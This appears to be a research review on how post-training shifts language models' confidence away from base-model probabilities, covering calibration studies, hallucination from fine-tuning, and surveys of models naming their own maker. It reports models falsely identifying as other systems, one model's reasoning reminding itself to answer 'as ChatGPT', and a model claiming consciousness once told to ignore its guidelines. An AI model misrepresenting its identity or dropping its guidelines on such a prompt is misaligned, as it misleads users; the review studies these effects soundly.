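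The most detailed test of transfer is by Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They sampled repeated answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini and measured how often its most common answer was right at each level of agreement. If answers with 90% agreement were right 60% of the time, for example, they trained the model to state a confidence of about 60% for those answers. After this supervised fine-tuning, the model could state a confidence without repeated sampling. The table shows the results of training on the first three sets of questions together.

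| Questions | In training? | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Yes | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA | No | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| LegalBench | No | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the higher AUROC reflects better discrimination between right and wrong answers. The gains were smaller on new subjects, and calibration on TruthfulQA became worse. Training on the raw agreement rates, which don't require known answers, instead of the measured accuracies produced similar discrimination. But it raised the ECE by 0.27, because the model's samples agreed with one another more often than they were right.

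Steyvers and colleagues also tested a closely related task, asking the model which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on either stated confidence or these comparisons alone didn't improve the other. Training on both improved stated confidence on new subjects more than training on stated confidence alone did. A model that learns to write accurate percentages may therefore not have gained a general ability to judge its own knowledge.

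### When a low base likelihood counts against a confident sentence

Suppose a chat model states 95% confidence in an answer, and its base model gives that answer a probability of 0.30, summed over all its wordings. The lower probability is a fair objection to the stated confidence only if the question has a single right answer. If the question is to name a prime number below 208, for example, there are 46 right answers. A base model that always names one of them, and is equally likely to name any, would give each a probability of about 2%. A chat model that names one could still be justified in stating near certainty.

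Both models also need to have the same information. If the chat model looked up the answer, worked through a calculation or learned the fact during post-training, the base model's low probability may be out of date. A low probability counts most strongly against the chat model's confidence when both models answer a short factual question from memory. Even then, a probability of 0.30 estimates the answer's chance of being right only if it is the base model's top answer and the base model is calibrated on similar questions. Otherwise, the low probability is only a reason to check the answer.

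As with the treaty's date, testing the objection requires many checked answers, in this case answers that the chat model gave with "95% sure", split into those with high base likelihood and those with low. If 96% of the high-likelihood answers and 50% of the low-likelihood ones are right, low base likelihood marks cases where the chat model's confidence is unwarranted. If about 95% of each group are right, the stated confidence was accurate for both, and low base likelihood was no reason to doubt it.

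## Experiments on what causes the gap

If a base model gives an answer a probability of 0.30 and its tuned version gives the same answer 0.95, post-training may have taught the model the fact or made a fact from pretraining easier to recall. It may also have made the model more confident on the same evidence, in which case the extra confidence isn't warranted.

These explanations predict different changes in accuracy. If post-training teaches the model a fact, accuracy should improve on that fact and little else. If it improves the model's access to what it already knows, accuracy should improve on facts that post-training never mentioned. If it makes the model commit more firmly to the answers it already gives, confidence rises but accuracy stays the same. Several of these can happen in one model, so experiments have to vary them separately.

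### Wrong answers that leave probability on the right one

Yeom and colleagues measured how much probability a model assigns to the right answer just before it writes a wrong one. They summed the probabilities of the first tokens of the right answer's accepted names.

They tested nine tuned and nine base models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 3,000 short factual questions each. A wrong answer counted as a "commitment failure" if this sum was at least 0.2. In tuned models, these failures made up 16% to 47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size in both families.

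In about a fifth of the failures, the model's first token doesn't begin any accepted name. For Saint Basil's Cathedral, for example, the tokens that begin an accepted name had a total probability of 0.501, but this was split mainly between "Saint", "C" and "St", so the wrong token "Mos" was the most likely single token, at 0.312.

Adding up the probabilities of the tokens for each answer and choosing the answer with the highest total would fix this example, but it rarely helps. When Yeom and colleagues tried it on the errors that began with a wrong token, it corrected about 6% of them in the largest base models and about 2% in the largest tuned ones. In those tuned models, nearly all of the right answer's probability was on one token, and the wrong token typically had 1.45 to 1.65 times as much.

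The best evidence that larger tuned models commit more firmly to their errors is the probability they give the wrong token. Among errors that began with a wrong token, this probability averaged 0.31 in the smallest tuned Qwen model and 0.57 in the largest. In tuned Llama models, it rose from 0.33 to 0.49. It stayed near 0.30 in base models of all sizes, so greater size raised it only in tuned models.

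This comparison has weaknesses. A base model and its tuned version make different errors, so their averages cover different questions. Three of the small Qwen base models tended to begin with a line break instead of an answer, which left only 9 to 34 cases for each. The Llama pairs show the same pattern with more cases, but a stricter test would compare both models on the same questions.

Tuning doesn't explain how often commitment failures occur. The table gives these failures as a share of each model's wrong answers. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, include only errors that began with a wrong token.

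| Model | All failures, base | All failures, tuned | Wrong first token, base | Wrong first token, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18% | 16% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27% | 28% | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 33% | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 47% | 11.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 42% | 41% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The rate also rises with size in base Llama models, and within the largest pairs, the base and tuned models hardly differ on the stricter count. Tuning mainly changes how the probability is distributed. In the 72-billion-parameter Qwen pair, the right answer's tokens had a probability between 0.1 and 0.4 in 27.5% of the base model's errors but 8.7% of the tuned model's. The tuned model more often gave them either very low or high probability, as expected if tuning sharpens the distribution.

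### Do the models know the answers they miss?

Most of Yeom and colleagues' cases don't support their conclusion that larger models "misfire more often on what they know". In four fifths of the failures, the model starts with a token that fits the right answer and then names something else, such as Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith. If the model gave "Adam" a probability of 0.9 as the start of "Adam Levine", the measure would still count all 0.9 toward Adam Smith.

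The paper's figures for the tuned Qwen3.5 9B suggest that this happens often. In 262 of the model's 667 failures, the right answer's possible first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.8. That left at most 0.2 for wrong answers that began differently, so in nearly all of these cases the model must have begun with a token that the right and wrong answers share.

Some of the failures may be correct answers. The grading checks whether a reply contains an accepted name, so it would reject "Saint Basil's" if the list had only "Saint Basil's Cathedral". It would also accept "George Washington Carver" for "George Washington", although the paper uses that pair to illustrate a wrong answer that begins like the right one.

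Counting only errors that began with a wrong token reduces the largest Llama model's rate from 47% to about 10%. Even 10% may be too high, because "Saint" could begin the name of another cathedral and "C" could begin almost anything.

A model can also leave probability on the right answer just because it is uncertain. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives one answer 0.6 and another 0.4 on each of 100 questions. It will get about 40 wrong, and all 40 will count as commitment failures. The 0.4 shows that the right answer was a candidate, but not that the model had better evidence for it than for the answer it gave.

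Better evidence of knowledge would be the same model giving the right answer under other conditions. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, used this approach in three steps:

1. They selected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently, once with its most probable answer and five times with sampling.
2. They put each question after a short introduction and kept the cases in which the answer became wrong. In one introduction, the writer asks for help with a big school project. In another, a student called Bob takes a test that he only needs to pass.
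3. They checked whether the model's certainty in the wrong answer exceeded a threshold chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors exceeded the threshold. Confident errors appeared in both the base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, so post-training isn't needed to produce them, but it does seem to increase the models' confidence in their errors. With the school-project introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

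The story about Bob may itself have caused the base models' errors, because it says that Alice is smarter, and a model that predicts text might reasonably give Bob a wrong answer. The school-project introduction contains no such hint, so it is the cleaner test. The researchers also gave the tuned models a conversation format and the base models plain text, so the higher certainty after tuning may come partly from the format. *HACK* (2025) classifies errors more generally by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is.

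Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale whether models can access the facts they have stored, in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave 13 models the original passage, cut off just before the fact. A model counted as having stored the fact if it could supply it by completing the passage or answering a question about it. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four differently worded questions without the passage, two of them with subject and object reversed.

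Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. A model can therefore become more accurate without learning anything new, which may justify a tuned model's higher confidence. The test passages might help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. They also didn't compare base models with their tuned versions, so their results don't show how much post-training improves recall.

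### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

Controlling the training data separates the explanations more directly. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first asked a PaLM 2 base model each question 170 times, using ten different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, and divided the rest into three levels, from facts it always got right to facts it got right only occasionally. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of these facts and tested them on other facts.

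The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped at the best point on a validation set, the unknown facts did little harm, because the model had learned few of them. With longer training, it learned them all and became less accurate on other questions. After full training on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 55.8% of questions about facts it had previously always got right, down from 95.6% at the best stopping point.

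A simple equation fits the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$). If $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, as fractions of the training set, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

in percentage points. With a half-and-half mixture, learning only the known facts gives an accuracy of about 40.6%, and learning everything gives about 36.4%.

In the same experiments, training on facts that the model got right only some of the time raised accuracy on other facts of this kind to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on facts it always got right. None of the test facts had appeared in training, so the model must have become better at accessing what it had already stored.

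Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, investigated why learning new facts makes a model less accurate on old ones. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts first rose to 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown ones. When they trained the model only on known facts, accuracy reached 96% and stayed there, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the loss.

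One possible cause is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess. Another is that the model runs out of storage. To test both, Kaplan and colleagues taught models the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After training on a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with realistic names and by at most 4 with random labels. Either cause should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

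Their explanation is interference between similar names. In a simplified model of memory, let $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ be the internal representations of a new and an old place, and $u_y$ the output direction for country $y$. If training teaches that the new place is in country $a$, the score of country $y$ for the old place changes by

$$\eta\,\bigl(u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar u)\bigr)\,(k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}}),$$

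where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the places' representations are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece can therefore push the model towards placing Milan in Greece, while the same lesson about a random label has little effect on Milan. As the explanation predicts, names that were partly random caused intermediate damage.

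A tuned model can thus come to prefer a falsehood nobody taught it. The effect also occurred with ordinary instruction data. After SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on factual questions was 2.6 points below the base model's. Adding a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model prevented this loss. According to research reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), learning new facts also makes the names in their answers more probable in unrelated contexts. That would raise confidence in an answer without any evidence for it.

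These experiments mainly measured accuracy. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the same distinction between known and unknown data to study calibration. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on equally large sets of multiple-choice science questions, with the share of known questions ranging from 0% to 100%. Training on more known questions generally worsened calibration, both on the same kind of question and on two other tests. Even a set with 20% known questions led to worse calibration than a set with none.

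When the model was trained only on known questions, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. When it was trained only on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better (an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for known questions, after 600 steps). Wang and colleagues conclude that a model fits familiar data too quickly and becomes overconfident.

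The selection of training questions may explain much of this. If a model already answers every training question correctly, training with cross-entropy pushes its confidence towards 100%, which is justified on those questions. The test set includes harder questions, for which that confidence is too high. This fits the theory, which predicts calibration only on questions like those in training.

Removing a quarter of the known data improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another, so removal alone isn't a reliable remedy. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the known examples but used methods such as label smoothing to limit the model's confidence on them. This reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with little change in accuracy, which supports the view that known examples cause much of the overconfidence. All of their models had already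 been instruction-tuned, so the experiments show the effects of further fine-tuning, not those of a base model's first tuning.

Unfamiliar data can improve calibration in one experiment and reduce accuracy in another without contradiction, because a model that forgets facts can remain calibrated if its confidence also falls. The experiments also used different data. Science questions share principles that a model can apply to new questions, whereas learning one town's location barely helps a model locate another.

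### The same prompt with different weights

A tuned model may do worse than its base version because of the chat format rather than the training. Khalil and Mourad tested this in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) with 100 questions about the areas of places. They gave the base models unfinished sentences to complete, and gave the tuned models both these sentences and ordinary chat questions. An answer within 5% of the true area counted as right.

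| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, completion | Tuned, chat | Right in at least one sample, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.84 → 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.95 → 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.87 |

The first three columns of figures give the accuracy of each model's most common answer. Using the base model's prompt hardly helped the tuned models, so the changed weights caused most of the loss. The loss was large for both Gemma 3 models and small for Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo.

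Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 27B had forgotten facts, because the right area often didn't appear in any of its samples. But sharpening would also make it disappear, since an answer with a 2% probability is missing from 12 samples 78% of the time. Sampling the tuned model at a higher temperature would help show whether the right answers are gone or only rare.

Sharpening alone can't explain the lower accuracy, since it leaves the top answer unchanged. Post-training must have made some wrong answers more probable than the right ones. Interference of the kind Kaplan and colleagues found is one possible cause. Four model pairs are too few to show how common such losses in accuracy are.

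### Internal signals for known and unknown names

Looking inside the models can show whether post-training created a mechanism or reused an existing one. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's hidden states into many features, with only a few active at a time. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature that was active after familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, and another that was active after unfamiliar ones, such as "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguished familiar from unfamiliar athletes, films, cities and songs.

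The researchers then changed these features in the chat version while it answered 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Adding the unfamiliar-name feature made the model refuse almost all of the questions, and removing the feature from the model's weights made it refuse much less often. Adding it could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the familiar-name feature led the model to invent details about an athlete who doesn't exist.

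Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour, declining to answer. This is an elicited skill rather than new factual knowledge. It can still produce a large gap, because a refusal takes probability away from every possible answer. The experiment doesn't show that the model knows the fact in question, since a model can recognize an athlete's name without knowing his birthplace. The changes were also about twice the normal size of the hidden state, and they had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

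Other studies find that much of the relevant structure comes from pretraining. Du and colleagues gave models pairs of true and false statements, such as a city with the right or wrong country. They copied hidden states from the true statement into the false one, one position and layer at a time, to map where this moved the model's verdict towards "TRUE". The maps for Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version were nearly identical, with correlations of at least 0.98. Hidden states copied from the base model into the tuned one almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed, so post-training had kept the old representations and added new ones.

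*H-Neurons* (2025) reports that a classifier trained to detect false answers from particular neurons in tuned models also works on their base models. A later test, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that such neurons predict errors but did not confirm that they are special. Many other neurons carry overlapping information, and which neurons are selected depends partly on the subject of the questions.

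Some signals are already present before post-training, which makes it less likely that a gap always means new knowledge. But a signal that survives post-training doesn't explain why the probability of a particular answer rose. Finding the cause requires changing the prompt or the training and measuring the gap again.

### Causes and their controls

The table lists five causes of a gap and, for each, an experiment that separates it from the others. None of the studies above ran all five experiments on the same pair of models. The experiments that repeat post-training require the developer's training data, so they are practical mainly for fully open models.

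Training a model on a new fact, such as the name its developer gave it, can change its probabilities in the same way as training it on a falsehood, because the same loss raises the probability of either one. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from outside the model.

| Cause | Control experiment | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Format mismatch | Give both models the same text, in a format that both can handle. | The gap disappears although the weights still differ. |
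| Sharpening | Fit one temperature that makes the base model's probabilities match the tuned model's on half of the questions, then apply it to the other half. | The adjusted base probabilities match the tuned ones on the new questions, and the top answers stay the same. |
| Newly taught fact | Repeat post-training without the examples that state the fact, and check the answer against an outside record. | The gap disappears for this fact but remains for others, and the record confirms the answer. |
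| Taught falsehood | Repeat post-training without the examples that state the claim, and check the answer against an outside record. | The gap disappears for this claim but remains for others, and the record contradicts the answer. |
| Elicited skill | Repeat post-training with examples of the same task that contain none of the tested facts. | Right answers still gain probability, including some that were not the base model's favourites, and accuracy rises. |

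## Surveys of what models say about their own identity

A chat model's answer to "Who made you?" is short, usually certain and easy to check against public records. A base model is least useful for checking this kind of answer. It could have learned the date of the treaty in the earlier example, because people had written about the treaty long before anyone collected the training text. But a model's own name and maker mostly become facts after people have written its pretraining text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that GPT-5, which lacked knowledge of its own model ID, sometimes treated "gpt-5" as a fake name.

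The pretraining text for a new Qwen model probably still includes many pages about Alibaba and earlier Qwen models, but none of them can show that the assistant in the present conversation runs on the new model. If half of the chatbots in the training documents name OpenAI as their maker, a base model that gives OpenAI 50% predicts the text well, but "OpenAI" is still the wrong answer unless OpenAI built the model. As with the myth about the Great Wall, a good match with the text is no reason to trust the base model on this question.

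### How developers train the answer

Developers usually teach a model its name with example conversations. Qwen's *MS-SWIFT*, a tutorial for a training tool, shows how to rename Qwen3 8B in about 30 minutes. The training set mixes 600 examples about identity with 2,000 ordinary ones, and the user sets the new name and maker in the command. The original model calls itself Qwen, trained by Alibaba Cloud. After training, it answers "who are you?" with the name swift-robot and says it was developed by swift. The reasoning it writes before the reply also uses the new name.

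ModelScope's *Quick Start*, a guide to the same tool, does this to a smaller Qwen model in ten minutes on one graphics card, using 1,500 examples, of which 500 are about identity. The two settings have no effect without the identity dataset, presumably because they fill in blanks for the name and maker in its answers. An older guide, ModelScope's *Self cognition best practice*, uses the name Xiao Huang instead and describes the training as "knowledge editing".

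A public dataset for an open model called Marin's Latest MoE is far larger, with 896,422 conversations and about 100 million tokens. Another language model wrote the users' questions in many styles, such as those of a fact-checking journalist and a teenager using slang. The answers come from a small stock of fixed sentences, such as "I was trained by the Marin Community." The assistant corrects users who insist that it is Gemini or an NVIDIA product, and replies that the information is not known when users ask for details the developers left out, such as the release date.

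The developers intend this dataset as a small part of a pretraining mixture. Base models often give their true maker's name a low probability, but one trained with this dataset would give it a high probability even before chat tuning.

### The assistant as a character

Identity training can build on characters that a language model has already learned. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the assistant as one such character. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and earlier AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about the kind of character who would give that reply to that prompt, and training makes the Assistant more like that character.

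In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Other researchers found a direction in the hidden states of chat models that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. The same direction exists in the base versions, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

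Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains. They also warn that current tools may be better at finding structures kept from pretraining than structures that post-training created, which would make the evidence for this account look stronger than it is.

On this account, a model's developer can state its name in training examples, or the model can infer a name from the Assistant's other traits. If the Assistant writes like ChatGPT, for example, its most likely name is ChatGPT, so the model could use that name even if nobody taught it to.

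### A survey of 190 models

In 2026, a researcher asked 190 models short questions about their identity without a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company places before a conversation. These instructions often include the model's name, which makes the questions trivial. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easily confused about their identity when queried through their programming interfaces. GPT-4o had particular trouble when asked which version of Claude it was.

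The researcher began with 238 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' servers. Some servers add hidden text to prompts, so the researcher sent one-word prompts such as "hi", checked how many tokens each server counted, and kept only models with at least one server that appeared to add none. That left 180 models, and the researcher ran ten more open models separately. Each model received eight questions in eight languages, five times each, at a temperature of 0.7, for 320 answers per model and about 61,000 in total. GPT-4o mini extracted the names from the answers. An answer counted as wrong if it named a different model family, so a Claude model that gave the wrong version of Claude still counted as right.

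About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. The 60% figure makes errors seem more common than they are, because a model that errs only 0.3% of the time has about a 62% chance of giving at least one wrong name in 320 answers. An earlier sweep, with 56 requests per model, found wrong names from 38 of 102 models, or 37%. The smaller number of requests probably explains part of the difference, though the earlier sweep also used only English and Chinese.

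Across all models, about 8% of answers gave a wrong name. Since half of the models were below 1%, the other half must have averaged more than 15%. When Kimi K2 and its later versions gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time, and the chat versions of Olmo consistently named ChatGPT. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers but used more than a dozen different ones. It seems to have no settled answer, whereas Kimi has a specific false one, at least some of the time. In the earlier sweep, Kimi K2.5 named another model in 39% of requests, once in reply to "hi", and DeepSeek V3's written reasoning included a reminder to respond "as ChatGPT".

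Errors were least common in English and most common in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Qwen2.5 models gave none in Chinese but many in Korean, Russian and Spanish. Identity training in one language evidently doesn't always carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.8 also made significantly more errors through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own, for reasons that remain unclear.

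Leading questions produced a different ranking of names. When the researcher asked "Are you X?" in English and Chinese, models answered yes most often for Qwen, then Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and almost never for Mistral or Llama. *STEMMA* (2026), which used conversations designed to make models misidentify themselves, found that most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as the maker.

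The survey sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so it probably understates how much probability models assign to rare wrong names. In a choice between two single-token names, one with a probability of 1% would appear in only about 0.14% of samples.

### Where the wrong names come from

When a model gives the wrong name, many people take it as a sign that its developer trained it on the outputs of another company's model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, of using about 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Kimi's consistent errors fit this explanation. However, a careful developer could replace "Claude" with its own model's name before training, and copying doesn't easily explain why Claude models sometimes call themselves Qwen or DeepSeek.

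Pretraining data is another possible explanation, since the web now contains a lot of text by and about chatbots. Olmo 3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times. A model with no better information about its identity could reasonably give the most common name.

An experiment in *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* shows how the two causes can work together. The researchers collected several chat models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions and removed every example that mentioned an AI system or company. They fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers and asked them 22 identity questions, eight times each. For comparison, they trained models on answers written by people. The table gives results for the base version of Olmo 3 32B.

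| Source of the training answers | Calls itself GPT | Calls itself Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| People | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not given | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not given | 54.0% |

The human-written answers contained no information about what Olmo was, yet after fine-tuning on them, the model gave the false answer "GPT" almost twice as often. Part of the increase came from the model naming some AI system more often, in 62.5% of its answers instead of 50.0%, but GPT's share of those named systems also rose, from 51% to 73%. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more confident in a false identity without giving it any evidence for that identity.

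The model claimed to be Claude 2.8% of the time after training on human answers and 52.8% of the time after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. The odds rose by a factor of about 38, as if the model had received evidence favouring Claude by 38 to 1. Claude had written the training answers, so it was a sensible guess for who writes in this style, but the model that had learned the style was not Claude.

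To test whether style was responsible, the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in broken "caveman" English and repeated the training on three chat models. The effect almost disappeared in two, but in DeepSeek V3.1 it fell from 66 points to 28, so the content of the answers also contributed there. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 had little effect on Olmo. Models that adopted their teacher's family name usually gave an older, better-known version. Both findings suggest the names come from associations learned in pretraining. The experiment used one training run per combination, so small differences may be due to chance.

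A model's name for itself is therefore weak evidence about whose outputs its developer trained it on. The name can also change quickly. According to the post *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs on July 17, 2026, and in none of 40 on July 20, probably because the developer had changed something on its servers. The post also points out that developers may train specifically against the answer "I am ChatGPT", once a common and embarrassing error. If so, a model that doesn't call itself ChatGPT may still have been trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and a model may call itself Claude partly because its developer trained it not to say "ChatGPT".

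### What base models answer

Neither sweep measured base likelihood. No published study appears to have used one scoring rule to compare a released chat model's confidence in its own name with its base model's probability for that name. The experiment with Olmo comes closest, because the researchers also sampled identity answers from nine base models before fine-tuning them. GPT was the most common AI identity in all of them except Pythia, an older model, and Claude's share was larger in the newer ones. Two Qwen 3.5 base models often called themselves Qwen, which suggests that their pretraining data included identity examples.

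As with other base likelihoods, the figures depend on whether one counts non-answers. GPT accounted for 25.6% of all the Olmo base model's answers, but 51% of those that named an AI system. The experiment compared the base models with copies fine-tuned for the experiment, so the size of the gap for a developer's official chat model is still unknown.

### Four combinations of likelihood and truth

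In an invented example, a small company called Northlake trains a base model. When asked who made it, the base model assigns a probability of 1% to Northlake, 50% to OpenAI, and the rest to other companies and to replies that name nobody. After post-training, the chat model assigns 99% to Northlake. The chat model is right, despite the 98-point gap.

Sharpening can't explain this change, because it would have favoured OpenAI. Post-training raised the odds for Northlake from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801, using information from Northlake's staff, who knew who had built the model. A correction based on the base likelihood would mark the true answer as very doubtful and give the false answer "OpenAI" a much better score.

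The table shows all four combinations of base likelihood and truth. Eastmoor is another invented company, which had no part in making the model.

| Base likelihood of the answer | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| High | A model made by OpenAI names OpenAI. | Northlake's model names OpenAI. |
| Low | Northlake's model names Northlake. | Northlake's model, trained on a false name, names Eastmoor. |

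When an OpenAI model names OpenAI as its maker, a high base-model likelihood reflects OpenAI's fame and doesn't confirm the answer. A base model that another company trained on the same text would favour OpenAI just as much. If Northlake skipped identity training, its chat model might name OpenAI for the same reason, much as the Olmo chat models name ChatGPT.

The models' probabilities can't show which of the two answers with low base likelihood is true, because Northlake and Eastmoor could each start at 1% in the base model and end at 99% in the tuned model. Only a record of who trained the model can show that.

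A low base likelihood can count in favour of an identity answer. Models from many companies call themselves ChatGPT or Claude by mistake, so these names are weak evidence of who made a model. Hardly any model would name Northlake by accident, so if a chat model does so consistently, someone almost certainly trained it to, usually the company that made it. A confident answer about a treaty's date deserves a second look if its base likelihood is low, but a similar answer about a model's maker may reflect deliberate training.

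### The same training with a false name

If Northlake's engineers had replaced "Northlake" with "Eastmoor" in every training answer, the model would probably have given the false name just as high a probability. The MS-SWIFT tutorial shows how easy this substitution is, although it gives only one sample reply and no probabilities. The chat model's 99% therefore can't show by itself that the name is right.

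A child would fail the same test, because a child given a different name would have been equally sure of that one. We still say that children know their names. People also learn their dates of birth from others, since they can't remember being born. On this view, a belief from a reliable source can be knowledge even if the person would also have believed a lie.

A different test is whether the model's answer comes from a reliable source. If Eastmoor had really built the model, its engineers would have written the training examples, and the model would have named Eastmoor. The answer therefore does depend on the truth, because the people who write the examples know who built the model. The model's name depends even more directly on the developer, who can make "I am called swift-robot" true by choosing that name but can't change who did the pretraining.

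The comparison with a child is weaker in other respects. A child hears the same name from many people, sees it on documents and can notice a mistake, while a model may have only one source and no way to check it. Many models' trained identity is also easy to override. The post about Kimi K3 describes an experiment in which one line in the system prompt told seven models that they were a different model. In 29 of 38 combinations of model and false identity, the model accepted the new identity at least 90% of the time. This fits the view that a model's answer about its identity is only a trained response to a familiar question, which a different prompt can change.

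A model that accepts a false name in a system prompt could also be role-playing. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, contrasts a model with an actor playing Hamlet, who would say she is Danish on stage but not off it. Šekrst argues that a language model has no offstage because every answer comes from the same process of predicting text. The surveys without a system prompt come closest to an offstage test, and in them most models give their official names nearly every time.

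Whether this counts as knowledge depends partly on the definition, as in Fierro and colleagues' example of the platypus. A Qwen2.5 model that never gives a wrong name in Chinese but often does in Korean doesn't meet a definition that requires consistent beliefs. A model that gives its true name in every language more plausibly knows it, especially if the name also affects behaviour that nobody trained directly, as with Pangolin's German. Correcting a user who says "You're Gemini" is weaker evidence, since the Marin dataset includes examples of that reply too. In either case, the justification for 99% confidence comes from the developer's reliability, and the base model's 1% is little evidence of whether that confidence is justified.

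### Trained answers about feelings and knowledge cutoffs

Developers also train models to answer questions about feelings, but they aren't a reliable source for those answers. Northlake's engineers know who built their model, but they have no comparable way to know whether it feels anything.

Šekrst traced such answers through the training of an Olmo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. One test prompted the model with "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared six possible next words. The probability of "feelings" rose from 0.0013 in the base model to 0.246 after SFT, while "access" fell from 0.963 to 0.242. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the SFT data, compared with 0.28 in a close stand-in for the model's pretraining text. The large shift in probabilities clearly comes from the training data and is not evidence about whether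 the model has feelings.

The final model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a direct question. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. Šekrst applies a condition from the philosophy of testimony that a report is evidence of a state only if the state helped to produce it. People who compare two replies during preference training can't see the model's internal states, so they would reward the same denials whether they were true or false. The same objection applies to trained claims of having feelings. Human talk about feelings is also learned, but there is independent evidence that it depends on people's actual states. For example, reports of a sensation change with the strength of its cause.

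Marks and colleagues consider several ways to train a model to talk about emotions. One is to train it to give a standard reply that the matter is unclear and that it was trained to respond this way. This reply would be accurate about its own origin whether or not the model has emotions.

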